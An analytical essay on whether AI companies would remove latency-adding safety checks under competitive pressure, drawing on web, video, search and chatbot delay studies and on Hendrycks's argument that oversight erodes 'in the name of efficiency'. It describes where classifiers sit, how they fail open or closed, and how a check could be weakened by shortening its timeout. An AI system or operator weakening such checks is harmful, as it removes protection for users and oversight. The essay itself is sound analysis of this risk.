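# How much delay users tolerate, and whether safety checks that slow AI systems get cut

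## Response time, safety checks and the impatience argument

Latency is the time between a user's request and the system's response. Companies that run AI assistants often increase it by adding safety checks, which inspect a request, an answer or an action for harm or error and can stop or change it. The impatience argument is that competing companies will remove safety checks that cause delay because users won't tolerate it. It draws on research about the web, such as Krishnan and Sitaraman's 2012 finding that viewers begin to abandon an online video when it takes more than about two seconds to start. Whether the argument applies to AI systems depends on how long the checks take, where in the process they run and what users do when they have to wait.

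### From prompt to answer

When a user asks a chatbot to write an email cancelling a hotel booking, the prompt travels to a data centre and the model processes it before the first piece of the answer appears on the screen. That wait is called the time to first token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Most chatbots then stream the answer, showing it piece by piece while the model is still writing. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) delayed the first token by 2, 9 or 20 seconds and then streamed the rest at 25 tokens a second. At that rate a 250-token email takes 10 seconds to write, so a user with the shortest delay would see the first word after 2 seconds and the last after about 12.

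A check can stand at four points on this path. Take one that needs half a second, a round figure for illustration.

An input classifier labels the prompt as acceptable or not. If the assistant holds the prompt back from the model until the label arrives, the first word of the answer appears at 2.5 seconds. An output classifier then checks the answer passage by passage as the model writes it. The company can hold each passage until it clears, which delays the text by about half a second, or show the text immediately and cut it off if the classifier labels a passage unacceptable.

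A check that runs after the answer is written can read all of it, which a reviewer looking for factual errors may need to do, but it cannot start until second 12. If the system shows nothing until the check finishes, the first word appears at 12.5 seconds instead of 2. Only half a second of that added wait comes from the check, and the rest comes from not streaming the answer. The last place for a check is after the email is finished but before it is sent. A check there can still prevent an action that nobody could undo, and the user can read the draft while it runs.

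An asynchronous check runs while or after the user sees the content, so the user does not wait for it. However, some people see harmful text before the check catches it, and the check comes too late to stop an email from being sent or a file from being deleted. A cascade also saves time by running a fast check on all traffic and passing only suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate one.

The average wait understates the delay for users whose requests a cascade stops. If 2 requests in 100 go on to a three-second review, the average wait rises by only 0.06 seconds, but those two requests each take three seconds longer. Engineers therefore also report tail latency, the wait in the slowest cases, usually as the 95th or 99th percentile (99 requests in 100 finish within the 99th percentile). Someone who sends 50 prompts in a day has about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of hitting at least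 one of the slowest 1 percent, if slow cases occur at random.

Checks also time out or break. When that happens, a system either lets the content through (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed). Failing closed adds to the false refusals, or blocked harmless requests, that classifiers already cause by mislabelling. Checks also need extra computation, called compute overhead, which is separate from the extra time a user waits. A check that runs in parallel with the model may add no wait but still raise computing costs considerably, so a company might drop it to save money even if users are content.

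### Rules of thumb about waiting

Most advice on acceptable delay goes back to *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (Miller, 1968), in which an IBM psychologist listed seventeen kinds of response and gave most of them their own limits. A key press should register within 0.1 seconds, and the next page of a text should appear within one second. A frequent user looking up a record should have it within two seconds. Loading the programs for a work session could take 15 seconds, or at most a minute. Miller wrote that the two-second limit, which is the one people remember, "is not a universal requirement".

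Miller reasoned partly from conversation, where a silence of more than four seconds becomes embarrassing, and partly from short-term memory. A person in the middle of a step has to remember its details, and a wait at that moment causes mistakes. After finishing a step, which Miller called closure, people relax and tolerate much longer delays. In one of his examples, a manager enters a command to change a factory order. The system should confirm within four seconds that the command was understood, but it may take minutes to carry it out, because the manager's part is finished. A user who has just approved an email is in much the same position, and so may tolerate a check before it is sent.

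Miller called the limits his "best calculated guesses" and wanted researchers to test them on practised users doing real work. The limits concern concentration, and he set aside the business question of when customers go elsewhere. His only example of that was an airline that loses a fifth of repeat bookings when calls take too long, and he asked readers to assume the figures.

The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen reduced the scheme to three limits, which he restates in *The Need for Speed in AI* (Nielsen, 2023). A response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, one within 1 second doesn't interrupt the user's thoughts, and 10 seconds is about as long as users stay attentive. Nielsen published the limits in a 1993 book, credits Miller as their rough basis, and says they have lasted because the speed of the human nervous system is fixed. The article offers no new measurements to support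 them, but applies them to the AI tools of mid-2023, whose average response times ran from 4.4 seconds for Google's AI search to 41.3 seconds for ChatGPT with GPT-4. Image generators often took more than a minute, and Nielsen supposed that heavy demand had overwhelmed their servers. If so, many people were using these tools even though responses often took more than six times the ten-second limit. As evidence that speed attracts users, he cites Google's early search engine, which answered in under a second and won users from slower rivals. Its results also differed from theirs, so speed alone cannot explain the switch.

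Tan and colleagues question whether the old response-time limits suit chatbots. Researchers derived those limits from systems with predictable outputs, whereas chatbot users cannot predict the output, may interpret a pause as thinking, and often choose a slower model hoping for a better answer.

The "four-second rule" for web shops comes from a survey of 1,058 online shoppers in the first half of 2006. Akamai, a company that sells faster delivery of web pages, commissioned it from the firm JupiterResearch. According to Government Technology's *Research Identifies Four Second Threshold of Acceptability Web Page Response Times*, the firm concluded that four seconds was the longest an average shopper would wait before potentially leaving. *4-Second Rule?*, by the performance tester Barber (2006), reproduces the survey question, which asked how long people were typically willing to wait for a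 page and offered five bands, from under one second to more than six. Four seconds is the upper edge of the middle band. Barber objected that most respondents could not have told how long a given page took to load, and would have guessed too high.

Even taken at face value, the survey answers were milder than the rule. According to InternetNews' *Consumers Won't Abide Slow Etailers*, between 28 and 33 percent of shoppers would give up on a site slower than four seconds, so about two thirds would not. Three years later, after commissioning a second survey, of 1,048 shoppers, Akamai (2009) announced that the threshold had fallen to two seconds. In the same release, a Home Depot manager recommends Akamai's acceleration service. Cem Kaner, a reader of Barber's post, had a plausible explanation for such drift. People call four seconds acceptable because they guess that it is normal, and their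 answer will shrink as sites speed up. If Kaner is right, users judge a chatbot's speed by other chatbots, and a threshold from web shopping is of little use in setting a time limit for a safety check.

### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the impatience argument runs as follows.

1. Users leave when a service delays them.
2. Safety checks add delay that users notice.
3. Companies see the loss, and rivals gain from it.
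4. No law, contract or cheaper design prevents the cut.

Therefore competing companies remove the checks.

Evidence on the first premise comes mainly from two measures. The abandonment rate is the share of users who give up before the thing they asked for begins, and the continuation rate is the share of chatbot replies after which the user sends another message. If a company slowed the answers of randomly chosen users and neither rate changed, the premise would be false for that service at that delay. Users who abandon an assistant that takes 20 seconds may not care whether it takes 2 seconds or 2.5, and only that difference is relevant to a safety check that adds half a second.

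For the second premise, the thing to measure is the time that real checks add, set against the wait that users already have. Miller cites a useful yardstick from laboratory tests in which people compared the intervals between clicks. With intervals of two to four seconds they could tell a difference of 8 percent three times out of four, so that 2.16 seconds was just distinguishable from 2. For intervals between 6 and 30 seconds the margin was 10 to 15 percent. On a ten-second wait, then, a check could add a full second before an attentive person would reliably catch it, and Miller expected wider margins in ordinary use. (A delay too small for anyone to notice might still change behaviour slightly across millions of users. That would rescue the argument, but in a weaker form.)

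The third premise combines several claims. A company has to detect the loss, which is hard because usage figures don't distinguish a user who quits over a false refusal from one who quits over a delay. The departing user then has to go to a rival rather than give up on the task, and the rival has to be faster because it lacks the check. Evidence that customers prefer the checked product would reverse the premise, since the company that cut its checks would lose business.

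The fourth fails wherever a regulator or a large customer requires the check. It also fails if engineers can make the check fast or save the time elsewhere, since users benefit equally whether half a second is saved on the model or on the classifier. The useful evidence on this point is what companies have done with slow checks under competition, along with experiments on how people behave in simulated AI races.

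A company could also weaken a safety check without removing it. If the company shortened the time limit and let the check fail open, users would get most of the speed they would gain from removing the check, but little of its protection.

### Who has argued it

Hendrycks (2023) makes parts of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that competition will select for AI systems with undesirable traits, and tells a story, which he labels speculative, of how human control might erode. Overseers at first examine AI outputs carefully, but after months or years without a correction, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency". In this story, the company that pays for the overseers is the impatient party, and users' waiting time plays no role.

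Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, come closer to the third premise. They write that firms with rigorous safety procedures "will be slower" and may lose to less careful competitors. Their examples concern slowness in bringing products to market. Ford planned to bring out the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions, and Boeing hurried an updated airliner to market to compete with Airbus. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also describe pressure to deploy AI systems before adequate safety testing.

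All of this concerns delay in releasing a product, not delay in each response. A company bears a release delay once per model, for weeks or months, and users of its existing product may never know of it. Users bear response delay with every request, for fractions of a second or for seconds. Three months of testing before launch don't lengthen the time to first token, while an output classifier can slow every answer without delaying the launch. A company could easily rush its releases and keep its classifiers, or do the reverse, so evidence about one kind of delay is weak evidence about the other.

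The closest published argument about delay in single decisions concerns war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to speed up combat until humans cannot decide fast enough, which would push militaries to hand decisions over to machines. In their accompanying story, officers phase out the human in the loop because they fear that a slow response would leave them open to a surprise attack. The pressure to remove this slow check comes from an enemy rather than from customers. They also remark that people tend to choose the most convenient product at the moment, which resembles the first premise. None of these works combines all four premises, so the full argument is a reconstruction.

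Replies to Hendrycks are still relevant to the impatience argument. *The Selfish Machine* argues that market selection works through people with foresight, who may well select for docility and obedience even where competition is ruthless. By that reasoning, a bank or hospital might pay for a safer assistant even if its checks make it slower. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves propose regulation that holds all developers to a common standard. If such a rule covered checks on live traffic, the fourth premise would no longer hold.

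*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, made a different complaint, asking why Hendrycks had offered a verbal argument when economics and evolutionary biology both have formal models. The impatience argument is more exposed to this complaint than Hendrycks's own, because a company can measure the quantities involved: the seconds a check adds, the users lost per second, the revenue from each user and the expected cost of the harm that the check prevents. Stated only in words, the argument leaves open whether a half-second check drives away one user in ten or one in ten thousand, and a company would have little reason to cut the check if the second figure were correct.

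## What the two-second video finding measured

The two-second finding comes from records of ordinary people watching online video. In *Video Stream Quality Impacts Viewer Behavior*, Krishnan and Sitaraman (2013) analysed 23 million views (attempts to play a video) by 6.7 million viewers over 10 days. The videos came from 12 providers of news, sport, television and films. All were available on demand, as Krishnan and Sitaraman left live broadcasts for later work. About 79 percent of the views came from North America.

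The providers had built a plug-in from Akamai into their video players. It recorded when a viewer clicked play, when the video started or froze, and when the viewer gave up by closing the tab or clicking on something else. If a provider showed an advertisement first, timing began afterwards, when the player requested the video itself.

### How many viewers would leave

A viewer whose video starts after one second never reveals whether they would have waited for five. The authors therefore had to estimate what share of viewers would leave if every video took exactly *x* seconds to start. For this Krishnan and Sitaraman used the following formula:

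AbandonmentRate(*x*) = 100 × Impatient(*x*) / (Impatient(*x*) + Patient(*x*))

Impatient(*x*) is the number of views that people abandoned after waiting less than *x* seconds. Patient(*x*) is the number of views in which people waited at least *x* seconds. A view whose video started before *x* seconds counts in neither group, because nobody can tell whether that viewer would have waited *x* seconds.

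The estimated abandonment rate is close to zero for the first two seconds and then climbs quickly. The authors report that a straight line fitted to the early part of the curve rises by 5.8 percent for each extra second. They must mean percentage points, because 5.8 percent of a rate near zero would be almost nothing.

Sitaraman also gives rounder figures in his lecture slides, *The Billion Dollar Question in Online Videos*, saying that about 25 percent of viewers have left after 5 seconds and about 50 percent after 10. KUNC's *In video streaming rat race fast is never fast enough* (2013) quotes him giving nearly the same numbers.

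These figures do not match the 5.8-point slope. A line rising 5.8 points a second from zero at 2 seconds would reach only 17.4 percent at 5 seconds and 46.4 percent at 10. The curve rises by about 8.3 points a second between seconds 2 and 5, reaching 25 percent, and then by about 5 points a second until second 10. The paper does not give the range of delays used to fit the line, so 5.8 is best read as a rough average. The published estimate for a five-second wait is better taken from the curve than from the slope.

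### Where the formula goes wrong

The curve is probably too high, because the formula discards some of the evidence that viewers are patient.

| Period | Waiting at the start | Leave | Video starts | Waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to second 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 700 | 300 |
| Second 2 to second 3 | 300 | 15 | 190 | 95 |
| Second 3 to second 5 | 95 | 10 | 0 | 85 |

By second 5, 25 viewers have left and 85 are still waiting, so the formula gives 25/110, or 22.7 percent. This leaves out the 190 people whose videos started at second 3, even though they had waited at least as long as the 15 who left before them. The formula therefore counts those 15 out of 110 people instead of the 300 they came from.

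Statisticians usually handle such records with the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients drop out of a study before it ends. It counts each viewer only for the time that viewer spent waiting. Of the 300 people waiting at second 2, 285 (95 percent) had not given up by second 3. Of the 95 whose videos had still not started, 85 (89.5 percent) held out until second 5. Multiplying the two percentages gives 85 percent who would wait five seconds and 15 percent who would leave. If the 190 viewers whose videos had started had instead kept waiting and behaved like the other 95, about 20 more people would have left, for a total of 45 out of 300, which is also 15 percent.

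If a video's start time is unrelated to its viewer's patience, any error in the formula's result is an overestimate. Let *F* be the true share of viewers who would leave before *x* seconds, and *S* the share of videos that need at least *x* seconds to start. As a share of all views, the patient group is then *S* × (1 − *F*). The impatient group is at least *S* × *F*, and usually larger, because it also includes people who gave up on videos that would have started before *x* seconds. The formula therefore gives *F* or a higher share.

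This bias cannot explain the flat stretch at the beginning. It only pushes the estimate up, so where the estimate is near zero, the true rate must be too, and the two-second threshold still holds. The figures of a quarter of viewers lost at 5 seconds and half at 10 are less certain. Correcting for the bias would lower them by an amount that depends on how many videos started in between, which Krishnan and Sitaraman do not report.

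A second bias may work the other way. Mobile viewers in the study were more patient than others. If their videos also start later, they make up a growing share of the people still waiting as the seconds pass, which would make the curve too low for viewers in general. The Kaplan-Meier estimate would have the same bias unless someone calculated it separately for each type of connection.

### What the authors tested for cause and effect

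Krishnan and Sitaraman present their work as the first evidence that video quality causes changes in viewers' behaviour. But for the effect of startup delay on abandonment, they report only a correlation and the fitted line. They grouped views into narrow bands by startup delay, calculated the share of views abandoned in each band, and found a Kendall correlation of 0.72 between the delay and that share. Kendall's measure compares the bands in pairs. Ignoring ties, 0.72 means that the slower band had the larger share of abandoned views in 86 percent of pairs.

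A correlation like this could appear even if the delay drove nobody away. Suppose that 5 percent of waiting viewers leave every second for an unrelated reason, such as a phone call. If half of the waiting videos start in the third second, 5 views are abandoned in that second for every 50 that start, so abandoned views make up about 9 percent of the total. By the tenth second only the worst connections are left. If just 5 percent of the waiting videos start in that second, abandoned views make up 50 percent. The share rises because fewer videos start, while viewers leave at the same rate. This cannot fully explain the real data, because phone calls would also have interrupted people in the first two seconds, when almost nobody left.

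Some of the viewers who left would not have stayed long anyway. Half of all views played for less than 35.4 seconds, which the authors attributed to people sampling one video after another. A viewer who gives up after waiting five seconds might otherwise have watched only ten seconds of the video. The view still counts as abandoned, although the provider lost only those few seconds of attention.

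The causal evidence comes from quasi-experiments, which use existing records to make comparisons that resemble a randomised trial. The researchers compared matched pairs of views. To study freezing, they took every view in which the video had frozen for at least 1 percent of its length. They paired each with a randomly chosen view of the same video, in the same country and on the same type of connection, that had reached the same point without freezing. They then divided the difference in playing time by the length of the video. They used similar pairs to study three other questions.

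| Comparison | What the pairs had in common | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Video froze for at least 1% of its length, or not at all | Video, point reached, country, connection | Viewers played 5.02% less of the video after freezing |
| Short video or long video | Provider, country, connection | Viewers of short videos gave up sooner, by a net 11.5% of pairs |
| Fibre or mobile connection | Video, country | Fibre viewers gave up sooner, by a net 38.25% of pairs |
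| Failed visit or normal visit | Provider, country, connection, time, earlier viewing | Viewers returned less often within a week of a failure, by a net 2.32% of pairs |

None of these comparisons is between a slow start and a fast one, so the paper did not use its best method to test its best-known result.

The freezing result is the most convincing, because the two viewers in a pair had seen the same part of the same video. For a 40-minute episode, 24 seconds of freezing went with about two minutes less viewing. In the pairs behind that average, the undisturbed viewer watched longer in 28,810 and the viewer whose video froze watched longer in 23,218, a split of roughly 55 to 45 (Sitaraman, *Network Performance*, 2013). So freezing shifted behaviour, but many viewers who experienced it still watched longer than their partners. An output classifier that pauses a chatbot's answer halfway through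 would interrupt users in a similar way.

In the comparison of short and long videos, the viewer of the short video gave up sooner in 43,954 of 78,840 pairs, or 56 percent. The "net" result is that share minus the share of pairs in which the viewer of the long video gave up sooner. The authors had expected short videos to lose viewers sooner because research on queues found that people wait longer for something they value more. They point out that travellers accept a half-hour check-in for a four-hour flight but not for a ten-minute bus ride.

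For fibre and mobile, a net 38.25 percent means that the fibre viewer gave up sooner in about 69 pairs out of 100, and the mobile viewer in about 31. On these figures, the fibre viewer gave up sooner more than twice as often, although Sitaraman's review describes that viewer as 38.25 percent more likely to do so.

The tests of video length and connection type compared only viewers who had abandoned their video. They show which of these viewers gave up sooner, but cannot show whether more people would leave if the delay grew. Fast starts may also distort the comparison between connection types. If fibre videos usually start within three seconds, fibre viewers who abandon a video must usually do so before then, and those who would have waited eight seconds are rarely counted because their video has already started. Part of the 38.25 percent may therefore reflect how quickly the videos started.

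The paper attributes the gap in patience between fibre and mobile viewers to expectations, since people used to speed are more easily disappointed. Its other results fit this explanation only loosely. Mobile viewers were much more patient than everyone else, by a net 33.81 percent even against DSL, the slowest of the three wired connections. DSL viewers were more patient than fibre viewers by only 2.67 percent, and the comparison of DSL with cable was inconclusive. If expectations of speed were the main cause, the gap between DSL and fibre should have been larger. Something else about watching on a phone may account for most of the difference.

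The result on return visits concerns videos that failed to play. Before matching, 8 percent of viewers came back within a day of a failed visit, compared with 11 percent after a normal one. The nearest equivalent for a safety check is a false refusal, or a check that breaks and blocks the response, since in both cases the user gets nothing.

### The authors' caveats and their employer

Krishnan and Sitaraman write that their work is not "a definitive proof of causality", and that unmeasured differences between viewers, such as age, could affect the results. In his review, Sitaraman adds that in many places they knew only a viewer's country, which is a poor guide to income. They considered a randomised experiment but decided against it because deliberately slowing down videos for large numbers of people seemed too difficult and expensive, and perhaps unethical or illegal. However, Akamai had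 run small controlled experiments on viewers about ten years earlier, and used the results to design a feature that makes live streams start faster.

Krishnan worked at Akamai, and Sitaraman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts, had helped to build its network and held the title of Akamai Fellow. Akamai, which sells faster delivery, later used the study in its marketing. Its page *The financial impact of video that doesn't engage viewers* offers readers "hard facts" about how poor delivery loses them business. The two-second rule for video and the four-second rule for web shops both came from work that Akamai supported and could use to sell its services. Akamai's interest does not make the video measurements wrong, and the authors describe their methods in enough detail for others to criticise them.

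Sitaraman's slides also report that viewers abandoned slow-loading videos about three times as often as advertisements shown before a video. He suggests that people expect the advertisement, know how long it will last and accept it in exchange for the video, whereas a loading delay is unexpected and might never end. The slides report no separate test of these reasons, and the difference may also arise because an advertisement gives people something to watch. Still, the result bears on how to present a delay, because waits of the same length can clearly have very different effects.

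### Experiments that slowed down search engines

Search companies ran the kind of experiment that Krishnan and Sitaraman thought impractical. Web Performance's *Velocity conference business impact of performance* (2009) describes how Google and Microsoft could each send a small portion of their real users to a modified version of the search engine and compare those users' behaviour with everyone else's. Because the company decides who gets the slow version, a poor connection or a dull page cannot explain the difference between the groups.

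Google added delays of 50 to 400 milliseconds and counted daily searches per user. Brutlag (2009), in *Speed Matters for Google Web Search*, reports no effect from the 50-millisecond delay. Users made 0.20 percent fewer searches over four weeks with a 100-millisecond delay, and 0.59 percent fewer over six weeks with a 400-millisecond delay. A 200-millisecond delay reduced searches by about 0.3 percent whether it came just after the top of the page or further down, after the advertisements. This suggests showing part of the page first did not help much, although one of those tests ran for six weeks and the other for four.

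Users with the 400-millisecond delay made 0.44 percent fewer searches in the first three weeks and 0.74 percent fewer in the next three. After Google removed the delay, they still made 0.21 percent fewer searches over the following five weeks. A test lasting a few days would have missed much of this effect. Brutlag gives no margins of error, which matters for differences this small.

These results show that delays shorter than two seconds can still reduce how much people use a service. Google's users searched less after an added delay of a tenth of a second, which Miller and Nielsen would both count as instantaneous if it were the whole wait. This is compatible with the video study, which measured whether people gave up while waiting. Almost nobody gives up on a video, or probably on a search, within 400 milliseconds, but over several weeks people may use a slightly slower service slightly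 less often.

Microsoft tried longer delays on Bing, its search engine. According to a list of results kept by WPO Stats, *Performance studies related to "2009"*, a one-second delay reduced revenue by 2.8 percent and a two-second delay reduced it by 4.3 percent. Searches per user fell less than revenue did, by 1.8 percent in the two-second test. The web-performance blog Stubbornella, in an account of the conference session where both companies presented their results, reports that a half-second delay reduced revenue per user by 1.2 percent. The two companies worked independently, as Perspectives' *The Cost of Latency* notes, so each result lends some support to the other.

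DBTA's *Experiments in Web Search Performance* also reports that when a Bing page arrived one second late, users took almost two seconds longer to respond. The magazine attributes this to people's attention wandering while they wait, which fits Miller's account of waits in the middle of a task.

DBTA also points out that Google users who were slowed down might have gone to another search engine or simply searched less. The counts do not show which happened, or whether any rival gained.

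A much larger figure, a 20 percent drop in traffic and revenue, often appears alongside these. It comes from a Google test, recounted in Coding Horror's *Speed Still Matters*, that showed users 30 results on a page instead of 10. The longer page took 0.9 seconds to generate and the usual one took 0.4, and Google's Marissa Mayer blamed the extra half second. But those users also saw three times as many results, so the test could not separate the effect of the delay from that of the longer page. When Google later changed only the delay, adding 400 milliseconds reduced searches by 0.59 percent, about a thirty-fourth of the earlier drop. The same post quotes a former Amazon employee who recalls "substantial and costly" losses from delays of a tenth of a second, but it gives no figures for them.

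*Speed Matters* (Brutlag, 2009), a Google blog post based on the company's experiments, advises designers to think twice before adding a feature that slows a site down if its benefit is unproven. A safety check would be vulnerable under that rule if the company had measured the effects of the delay but not the harm the check prevents.

People may not remember even a fairly long delay. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes a field study on X in which 1,256 participants waited about three extra seconds, once, when their feed first loaded. In a survey afterwards, only 24 of them (1.9 percent) mentioned the delay. The researchers concluded that such a delay is unlikely to disrupt browsing much. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and they may have been affected by the delay without mentioning it. Google's users probably could not have described a 100-millisecond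 delay either.

### Later studies of video

Later research on video supports the general claim that waiting puts viewers off, but it has not confirmed the two-second threshold or the slope. *Should I stay or should I go* (2019) analysed YouTube viewing and found that startup delay had less influence than freezing on how much of a video people watched. A drop in picture quality was the problem most closely associated with abandonment. These results are observational too, and the analysis relied on guesses about which viewers had left because the video bored them. If the pattern is right, viewers tolerate a slow start better than problems during playback.

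The threshold may also have changed. *Startup Delay Aware Short Video Ordering* (2024) reports that viewers of short videos, who scroll from one clip to the next, typically expect each to start in less than a second, while viewers of ordinary on-demand video tolerate several seconds. This extends the difference that Krishnan and Sitaraman found between short and long videos. It also suggests that two seconds was an average for the services and habits of 2012.

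Large randomised trials of video have since proved possible. In *Learning in situ* (2019), researchers ran their own streaming service and spent about seven months comparing algorithms that control how the video is sent, over 337,170 viewing sessions. They recorded startup time but assigned viewers to algorithms, not to particular delays, so the trial did not test the two-second finding. A similar trial that randomly assigned delays could test it properly.

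*DeLoad* (2025) comes closer to a company's own decision. It compared several methods of preloading short videos on a working platform for seven days. The method with the most freezing also had the lowest watch time, which fits the earlier findings. But two other methods had equal amounts of freezing and different watch times, so waiting time cannot have been the only cause of the differences in watch time.

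## How long users of AI assistants will wait

Researchers have studied delay in AI assistants mainly by slowing an assistant down on purpose while paid participants use it, or by searching the records of public chatbots for replies that happened to arrive late. The paid participants hardly changed their behaviour, even with delays of 20 seconds. Users of the public chatbots, who could leave whenever they liked, asked slightly fewer follow-up questions when replies were slow.

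### A delay before the first word

Tan and colleagues gave 240 American adults three short tasks to do with a chatbot running GPT-4o. About half created something, such as a slogan, and the rest worked on advice, such as a reply to a friend who wanted to become an artist. The chatbot took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start each answer, and the delay stayed the same for each person. Delays in real systems vary even more. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) lists median waits for GPT-5's first token from 0.9 to 52.6 seconds, depending on the reasoning setting and the prompt.

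People sent about as many prompts, and copied and pasted about as often, at every delay. The type of task made more difference. People sent an average of 6.20 prompts for creative work and 5.14 for advice. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of delay. With about 80 people at each delay and the spread in prompt counts that Tan and colleagues report, the averages of two groups would have had to differ by roughly 0.8 prompts, or 14 percent, to stand out from chance.

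The delay affected some ratings of the answers. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also found answers more useful after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19), but usefulness ratings after 20 seconds did not differ reliably from either. Ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding and trust, and of whether answers met expectations, did not vary with delay.

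The evidence is stronger for thoughtfulness than for usefulness. Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings, and testing more ratings makes it likelier that one will differ by chance. Dividing the usual .05 threshold by seven to correct for this gives about .0071. The thoughtfulness result (p = .007) just passes, and the usefulness result (p = .028) does not. Even the thoughtfulness ratings differed by only a third of a point, and all the groups rated the answers highly. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, the university's summary of the research, makes the preference for slower answers sound stronger than these results show.

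Many participants did not notice a delay. Afterwards, 27 percent of those who had waited 2 seconds before each answer said they had noticed one, compared with 66 percent at 9 seconds and 82 percent at 20. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, about 45 percent said it had little or no effect, and 31 percent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only 7 percent described frustration or a similar negative effect.

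These results don't show how many people would have left. Participants had to finish the tasks to earn their $4, and the study typically took 25 minutes. Tan and colleagues analysed only people who reached the end, so if the 20-second delay drove some volunteers away, the remaining group was more patient than the one that started. The results do suggest that long waits may discourage use. Twelve people said they had changed how they prompted because of the delay, for example by packing more into each prompt to avoid another wait, and seven of them were in the 20-second group.

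### Answers that appear all at once

In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied people using chatbots for their own purposes. Two of their three studies use records from compar:IA, a public website run by the French Ministry of Culture. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models side by side, and can vote for the better answer or call it a tie.

To save money, the site began storing answers in March 2026 and reusing them when another visitor typed the same opening prompt. It chose at random whether to show the visitor a stored answer or a new one. The developers meant to stream the stored answers as if a model were writing them, but a bug cut the pauses short. Stored answers took a median of 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for new ones.

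Voters tended to prefer answers that streamed over stored answers that appeared at once. In votes that picked a winner, a stored answer was 25.8 percentage points less likely to win than a new answer to the same prompt (margin of error about 9 points). Differences in wording cannot explain this, because Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had been voted on in both forms, and the same text won 57 percent of the time when it streamed and 29 percent when it appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect.

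One explanation is the labor illusion, the tendency to value a service more when its work is visible. Chen and colleagues take the idea from 2011 experiments by Buell and Norton, in which people used simulated travel and dating websites. Those who watched a display of the search while they waited valued the service more than those who got identical results immediately. The effect came from the display, regardless of how much searching was actually done. The display helped at every wait from 10 to 60 seconds, but people tended to value the service less as the wait grew. Streaming may have a similar effect because users see the answer being written. It may also make the text easier to follow, and the French records are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

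Visitors had a lower opinion of instant answers, but they were about as likely to ask a second question after a stored answer as after a new one. However, this test covered only prompts that several people had typed identically, such as a request for the capital of France. Ten prompts accounted for 62 percent of the answers, and fewer than one conversation in ten continued past the first answer.

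These votes bear on any safety check that must process a whole answer before users see any of it. If the assistant then shows the answer all at once, users may think less of it, and they will also have waited longer. The comparison is imperfect because the stored answers appeared almost immediately, and users might see a block of text that arrives after 12 seconds as more considered. A company can also avoid showing the answer all at once by releasing the approved text at a readable pace, but that takes even longer.

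### Busy servers as a natural experiment

The second study covers 324,029 compar:IA conversations in which both models wrote new answers. The median answer took 20 seconds from request to last word. Hard questions need long answers, which take longer to write, so simply comparing fast and slow replies would confuse the effect of the wait with the effect of the question. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how slow each answer was for its model, length and amount of reasoning.

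When an answer took twice as long as expected, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23.1 percent. Slow answers might still differ from fast ones in ways the researchers' adjustments missed. To account for such differences, the researchers used congestion at the companies that supply the models.

If one supplier's servers are overloaded one day, everyone who gets its models that day waits longer than usual, whatever they asked. If those visitors also ask fewer follow-up questions than people who got other models the same day, the wait is a likely reason. The overload works roughly like an experiment that slows down a random group of users. Chen and colleagues judged how congested a model was from its answers to other visitors, so that a visitor's own question could not affect the measure.

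The method assumes that congested days do not bring different people or different questions to the affected models. The records support this, since prompts were not longer on those days and visitors were not more experienced. The method also assumes that congestion affects visitors only by making them wait, which is harder to defend. Models produced less reasoning text on congested days, so their answers may have changed. The way the site handled requests also meant that one slow supplier could delay other visitors and possibly the page itself.

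The congestion estimate is close to the simpler one, at about 1.4 points for a doubling of the wait, but its margin of error runs from almost nothing to about 2.7 points. It is also extrapolated from small changes. A typical swing in congestion lengthened waits by about 10 percent and reduced follow-up questions by 0.19 points. Doubling a wait takes about seven such increases, compounded, and nobody knows whether users would respond to the later increases as they did to the first.

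Most of the loss came from very long waits. Chen and colleagues sorted conversations into ten equal groups by how slow they were for their type. In the eight fastest groups, where median waits ran from 10 to 40 seconds, visitors continued at nearly the same rate. In the slowest group, with a median wait of 111 seconds, the rate was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest. This breakdown is weaker evidence of cause and effect because it includes differences in speed that were not due to congestion. If it is right, delaying an answer from 20 seconds to 25 has very little effect on whether visitors continue, but the same delay could matter more when an answer is already unusually late.

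Asking one fewer question also doesn't mean a visitor has abandoned the assistant. Slow answers had no clear effect on whether visitors came back within a week, and someone may stop asking because the first answer was enough.

Slower answers did not win more votes. For a doubling of the wait, the estimates are consistent with anything from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. This does not contradict Tan's result on thoughtfulness, which compar:IA could hardly have reproduced. The site shows both answers only once both models have begun, so a late first word from one model delays both answers, and voters have no reason to credit either model for the delay.

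### Everyday use of ChatGPT

Visitors to compar:IA know they are testing models. For the third study, Chen and colleagues analysed 4.38 million replies from WildChat, a website that gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations. The replies dated from April 2023 to July 2025 and had a median time of 6 seconds.

The researchers compared models in use during the same hour, because busy hours attracted different users. On average, users sent another message after 39.2 percent of replies. That share fell by 1.8 percentage points each time the delay roughly tripled, for example from 6 seconds to 18, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.2 points. When the researchers compared only replies sent to the same internet address, the estimated drop rose to 6.7 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

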